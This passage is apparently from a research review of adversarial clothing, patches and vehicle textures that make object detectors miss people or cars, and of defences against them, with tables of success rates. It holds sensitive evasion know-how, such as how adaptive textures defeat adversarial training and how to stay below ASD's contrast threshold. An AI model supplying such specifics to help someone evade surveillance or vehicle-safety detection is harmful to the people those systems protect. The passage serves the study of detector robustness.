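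The order of the methods also changed in the filmed trial. AdvReal's YOLOv2 pattern had beaten T-SEA on YOLOv5 by 24 points in the digital test. Averaged over the six filmed conditions, T-SEA reached 90% and AdvReal's YOLOv2 pattern 82%, mostly because AdvReal dropped to 34% at 4 m in poor light. With about 37 pictures per condition, these averages are too uncertain to rank the two, but they do not confirm AdvReal's digital lead. The trial also provides no evidence about transfer beyond 4 m or to detectors outside the YOLO family.

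### Newer detectors and other designs

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* attacks several steps of detection at once. Its loss function trains the patch to lower confidence scores, distort the boxes and disrupt non-maximum suppression. Targeting steps that many detectors share is a reasonable way to try to make a patch work on other detectors. However, DETR and YOLO26 can work without non-maximum suppression, and disrupting it would then have no effect.

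Vehicle textures can also transfer between detectors of different designs. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* reports that a texture made for YOLOv5 reduced AP by 48.2% on Cascade R-CNN, a detector that refines its boxes in several stages, while the other camouflage methods reduced it only slightly.

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from images paired with text and search for whatever the user types, such as "person" or "red car". In principle, they should be harder to fool, because their training data differs from that of an ordinary detector and the user can repeat a search with other words. GLIP, one such detector, still had an AP of 0.675 on cars with the R-PGA texture, which Lou and colleagues had made for YOLOv3.

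That result comes from one texture on a car in a simulator. It suggests that such a model can be affected by a pattern made for a much older detector but still find most of the cars. A vision-language model that answers questions about an image would need a different test, because it may return a sentence instead of boxes. Anyone reporting a success rate for that kind of model would have to state the question and which answers count as a miss.

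### Garments on sale or on show

Artists and companies have also made clothes with adversarial patterns. In August 2026 the artist Simon Weckert showed a reporter a shirt with a pattern tuned on YOLO. He says he can't claim that it works on Berlin's police cameras, because their software is undisclosed. A test on YOLO can't establish that it does. The same limit applies to clothes from the company Cap_able and from Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project. A live demonstration shows only that a pattern worked on that occasion.

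Some of these patterns could well affect a system nobody has tested. Developers of camera software can build on freely available detectors, many of which were trained on COCO. A camera running a lightly modified YOLO model may use much the same features as the public version a pattern was made for. The digital results for T-SEA, AdvReal and AdvTiles, and AdvReal's filmed results on YOLOv5, show that an attacker doesn't always need to know the exact model.

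Each change made in turning a public detector into a working system can affect how well a patch works. For example, an operator may train the model further on its own footage. T-SEA's patch lost much of its effect on YOLOv5 when only the test photographs changed, and retraining would change the model as well.

A garment that worked on last year's software could also fail on this year's, and nobody outside the operator would know that the software had changed. In the AdvReal comparison, AdvTexture's ASR was 69.1% on YOLOv5 and 19.7% on YOLOv12, and T-SEA's fell from 50.7% to 21.7%. AdvReal's fell only from 74.5% to 70.1%, so an update need not defeat every pattern.

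The confidence threshold is usually just as hard to find out. In AdvReal's digital tests on Faster R-CNN, the patterns made for other detectors had a fairly low success rate until the threshold reached 0.7. On YOLOv5, the patterns' success rate stayed above 60% even at a threshold of 0.1.

Published research provides little evidence about how these attacks perform against systems in actual use. Xu and colleagues, T-SEA, AdvReal and AdvTiles all used published detectors. AdvReal presents its results as a security test for self-driving cars, but it tested general-purpose detectors rather than a car's own software. AdvSerial filmed with a real surveillance camera, which makes the images realistic, but it ran research detectors on the videos and did not test the camera owner's software.

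A useful test of a deployed system would need the operator's cooperation. The operator would have to record the software version and threshold and save the detector's boxes and scores, including those too weak to raise an alarm. Without those records, if no alarm sounded, the testers couldn't tell whether the detector had missed the person or a later rule had discarded the detection. They would also need control garments and would have to repeat the trial after each major update.

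## Testing against defended detectors

Operators can also modify a detector to resist adversarial patterns. Whether a garment still works then depends largely on what its designers knew about the defence. In an adaptive attack, they optimise the pattern against both the detector and the defence, while in a non-adaptive attack they reuse a pattern made for the undefended detector.

### Four kinds of defence

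Masking methods find suspicious regions and remove or weaken them before the image reaches the detector. Jedi (2023) slides a small window across the image and measures how varied the pixels inside it are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of pixels with a given value. H is 0 if all the pixels are the same and 4 if 16 values are equally common. Adversarial patches tend to score high, so Jedi marks the high-scoring areas, completes their outline with a neural network and paints over them. IDBD combines a similar measure with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and LGS dampens areas where those differences are large. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to locate patches.

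Clipping works inside the detector, where the network calculates a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each part of an image. Adversarial patches tend to produce unusually long vectors, so FNC (2021) limits their length. With a limit of 10, for example, it leaves (3, 4), which has a length of 5, unchanged and shrinks (30, 40), which has a length of 50, to (6, 8). This reduces the patch's influence on the result. APE does something similar, but only in regions it has marked as suspicious.

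For each training image, adversarial training searches for the small alteration that most increases the detector's error, then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Developers usually limit the alteration to faint noise, for example 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

A defensive frame is a border that the software adds to every image. UDF (2022) optimised the border's pixels together with an attacking patch, so that the border would counteract the patch.

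### Why masking suits a board better than an outfit

Researchers usually test square patches with sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch covers 10% of the area. Masking it leaves the head, arms and legs visible for the detector to recognise. An adversarial shirt and trousers cover most of the body, so even a perfect mask removes much of the person along with the pattern.

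Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on patches of different sizes. The defences located larger patches more accurately but were worse at restoring the detection of people. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet left the lowest attack success rate. Accuracy in locating patches therefore doesn't show whether the detector finds the person. The team left printed clothes and cars to future work.

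Masking can also remove ordinary clothing. In a digital test by Zhang and colleagues, SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's AP for people in randomly patterned clothes from 88.52% to 48.46%. PAD, another masking method, did well in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests but often mistook people for patches in filmed images. It also took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video.

### What happens when the patch grows

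FNC doesn't have to locate a patch, so a larger one should not cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues still tested the effect of size by pasting patches onto people in the Inria photographs and lengthening the edges in steps to 1.5 times the usual length. In the example above, that raises the coverage from 10% to 22.5%. Every patch had 300 × 300 pixels, so the optimisation had no more values to adjust in the larger ones.

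At the usual patch size, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an AP above 53% against every patch, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. As the patches grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60% against non-adaptive patches but fell sharply against adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the usual size, the adaptive patch lowered it to about the level of the undefended detector. Testing only non-adaptive patches would not have revealed this weakness at any size.

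### Nine defences against clothes

A much larger board would be awkward to carry, so the team moved to shirts and trousers. They used AdvCaT's rendering method but dropped the camouflage restriction and optimised the texture pixel by pixel. They also shifted the texture slightly at random during optimisation, because printed cloth never sits on a wearer exactly as it does on a 3D model.

The table gives the AP for rendered people in random and adversarial textures. An asterisk marks an adaptive attack.

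| Defence | Faster R-CNN, random | Faster R-CNN, adversarial | FCOS, random | FCOS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52% | 0.03% | 63.67% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 93.72% | 5.97%* | 91.56% | 5.24%* |
| FNC | 89.05% | 0.91%* | 74.40% | 0.15%* |
| LGS | 89.21% | 0.87% | 61.90% | 0.10% |
| IDBD | 88.31% | 1.72% | 64.11% | 0.05% |
| SAC | 48.46% | 0.43% | 29.60% | 0.04% |
| APE | 88.31% | 0.05% | 63.01% | 0.03% |
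| UDF | 73.25% | 1.51% | 76.15% | 6.74% |
| Jedi | 88.65% | 5.32% | 61.38% | 0.06% |
| NAPGuard | 87.35% | 0.08% | 62.46% | 0.02% |

Seven of the defences failed against a texture optimised without accounting for them, but adversarial training did not. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 62.65% against the texture made for the undefended version, and only an adaptive attack reduced its AP to 5.97%.

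For the physical trial with two actors, the team made four outfits: one optimised against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the adversarially trained version, one against the version with FNC, and one against all three together. The table gives the ASR measured from the footage. The team tested FCOS only digitally.

| Defence | Made for undefended | Made for adversarially trained | Made for FNC | Made for all three |
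|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
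| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The outfit made for the undefended detector succeeded in 96.09% of images against that detector, but in only 5.47% against the adversarially trained version. A defence can therefore stop clothes whose designers did not know about it. However, the outfit made for the trained version succeeded against it in 76.56% of images. If the team had filmed only the first outfit, adversarial training would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

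The outfit made for all three models had an attack success rate of 96.09% against the undefended detector (the abstract gives 96.06%) and at least 64.84% against every defence. With only two wearers, small differences between defences mean little. The optimisation included only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC, so the results for the other seven measure transfer. An outfit optimised against one of those seven might do better against it.

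SAC and NAPGuard have the same rates as the undefended detector in all four columns, so they apparently changed none of the outcomes on filmed clothes, although SAC had reacted strongly to rendered ones. Jedi also did much better in the digital test, where it had the highest AP of the nine against the joint texture, 17.24%, but it ranked only fifth on film. A digital ranking of defences may therefore not hold for real clothes.

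### Angle and distance

Zhang and colleagues also filmed the joint outfit from 4 m away at different angles. Most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on. From the front, the attack success rate was above 80% against every defence they tested.

They then varied the distance with the wearer facing towards or away from the camera. The attack success rate on the undefended detector averaged 99.22%. LGS and UDF reduced it sharply, especially beyond 6 m, while IDBD and Jedi worked better at close range.

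Averaged over all angles, the attack success rate fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% throughout. The team attributes the exception for adversarial training to the adversarially trained detector's poor performance on small objects. Some of that detector's misses at long range may not have been caused by the clothes, and testing a control garment would have shown how many.

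### Newer defences tested on full garments

In 2025 and 2026, overlapping teams from the same research group developed two defences and tested both against adaptive attacks on whole outfits.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added patches to the faint noise used in ordinary adversarial training. Their software places a square patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and alters the half that most affect the detector's error. It also adds faint noise to the whole image. Training with whole square patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, with an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the length of the patch's sides weakened the protection, lowering AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. The team suspects that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

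*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a masking method called ASD. ASD turns the image grey and measures the contrast in each block of 2 × 2 pixels. A block whose columns have brightness 0.9 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.8, and one with columns of 0.55 and 0.45 gets 0.1. ASD averages these values over neighbouring blocks and blurs areas where the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats the calculation at coarser scales to find larger shapes. Because coarse masks can blur a whole person, the detector runs on the original image and three masked versions, and the software merges the resulting boxes.

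An attacker who knows the limit can keep the pattern's brightness within a range of 0.17, so ASD never marks it. When the team did this with a patch, AP fell to 58.78% on a normally trained Faster R-CNN with ASD. Adversarial training defends against such patches because it prepares the detector for faint patterns. With both defences, the most effective of three adaptive attacks lowered AP only to 88.00%.

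The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP in the two papers' digital tests, which used adaptive attacks on the defended versions. The papers' figures nearly match each other for both the undefended detector and the ordinary adversarially trained one, so the rows are reasonably comparable.

| Defence | Inria, no attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
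| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| ASD and adversarial training | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Both newer defences are a large improvement, but at an AP of 55% to 70%, many people are still undetected or poorly ranked. Results vary by detector. On FCOS, AP against AdvCaT was 26.0% with PBCAT and 31.8% with ASD and adversarial training. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

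Defending the detectors seems to reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly on the Inria photographs. On the more varied COCO collection, Zhang, Chang and colleagues report that AP averaged over the stricter IoU requirements fell from 0.374 to 0.349. ASD also increased the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. PBCAT adds no processing time per image, but training Faster R-CNN with it took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for ordinary adversarial training.

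YOLO models are harder to protect this way. Adversarial training works best on a detector whose core network has already been trained that way, and Li and colleagues left YOLO out because they had no suitable core for it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues replaced the core of YOLOv8 and trained the modified detector themselves. Its AP on unaltered Inria photographs was only 66.25%, or 64.70% with ASD, while their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and FCOS both exceeded 93%.

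Neither paper tested its defence against an unconstrained texture. AdvTexture has to repeat, and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. The 2026 paper says no unconstrained texture attack exists, but the 2025 clothing study, which has the same first author, had already optimised its texture pixel by pixel. That texture lowered the AP of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 5.97%, far below the 30.5% and 39.6% in the table. PBCAT and ASD might also do worse against it.

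### Perfect scores on old clothes

Zhang, Chang and colleagues also tested their defences on 192 frames each from the original videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. The designers had made both outfits to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, so this was a non-adaptive test. The table compares the AP on those videos with the AP under adaptive attack in the digital test.

| Defence | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, filmed | AdvTexture, adaptive | AdvCaT, adaptive |
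|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 5.94% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| LGS | 0.44% | 98.83% | 3.91% | 4.25% |
| Jedi | 80.36% | 92.85% | 2.30% | 0.70% |
| ASD alone | 85.94% | 18.95% | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| Adversarial training | 99.01% | 100.00% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| ASD and adversarial training | 100.00% | 100.00% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

The team presents the perfect scores as evidence that the defence works in the physical world. However, adversarial training alone scored almost as well on film, so the videos can't show how much ASD adds to it. Jedi also looks effective on film but failed almost completely under adaptive attack. With LGS, the detector found nearly everyone wearing AdvCaT but almost nobody wearing AdvTexture, so even non-adaptive tests should include more than one outfit.

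The video evidence for PBCAT is weaker. Li and colleagues used four videos of the same two kinds of clothing and report only that the detector found the wearers "in most frames". Neither team made new clothes to defeat its own defence, although the 2025 clothing study had made them to defeat adversarial training and FNC.

There is less evidence for vehicles. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tested defences on simulated cars in CARLA, with SAC and a similar method, PatchZero, retrained on patches covering 25% of the vehicle's box. Both removed noisy patches but failed to detect an AdvCaT mosaic that resembled the surroundings. The comparison uses example images and gives no success rate for a car fully covered in a texture.

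### Checks across frames and sensors

A defence can also compare one frame with another. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a check for self-driving cars that compares the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier and searches for a patch if the difference exceeds a set limit. ADAV assumes that the earlier frame was free of attacks. If someone walks into view already wearing an effective garment, the detector may never draw a box around them, so ADAV would have no disappearance to detect.

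Other checks look for behaviour that does not fit the object. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested two of them, PercepGuard and VOGUES, against an adversarial umbrella used to mislead target-tracking cameras. Both raised many more alarms for the basic attack than for ordinary tracking. The paper attributes this, for VOGUES, to the pattern not fooling the detector in every frame. Clothes like AdvSerial, optimised to make detectors miss the wearer for many frames in a row, could trigger fewer alarms, but the test did not include clothing. *PapMOT* (2025) showed that printed patches can also attack the tracker itself by disrupting how it links objects from one frame to the next.

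Comparing different sensors is promising because a printed shirt does not change the wearer's shape or much change their heat. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies how mirrors can fool lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and proposes a monitor that flags disagreements between lidar and other sensors. This could in principle expose someone hidden only from the camera. But clothes made to fool paired visible and thermal cameras can weaken both signals, and the study did not test its monitor on clothing. According to the paper, the monitor could also raise false alarms in low light, when a camera may miss a real obstacle that lidar detects.
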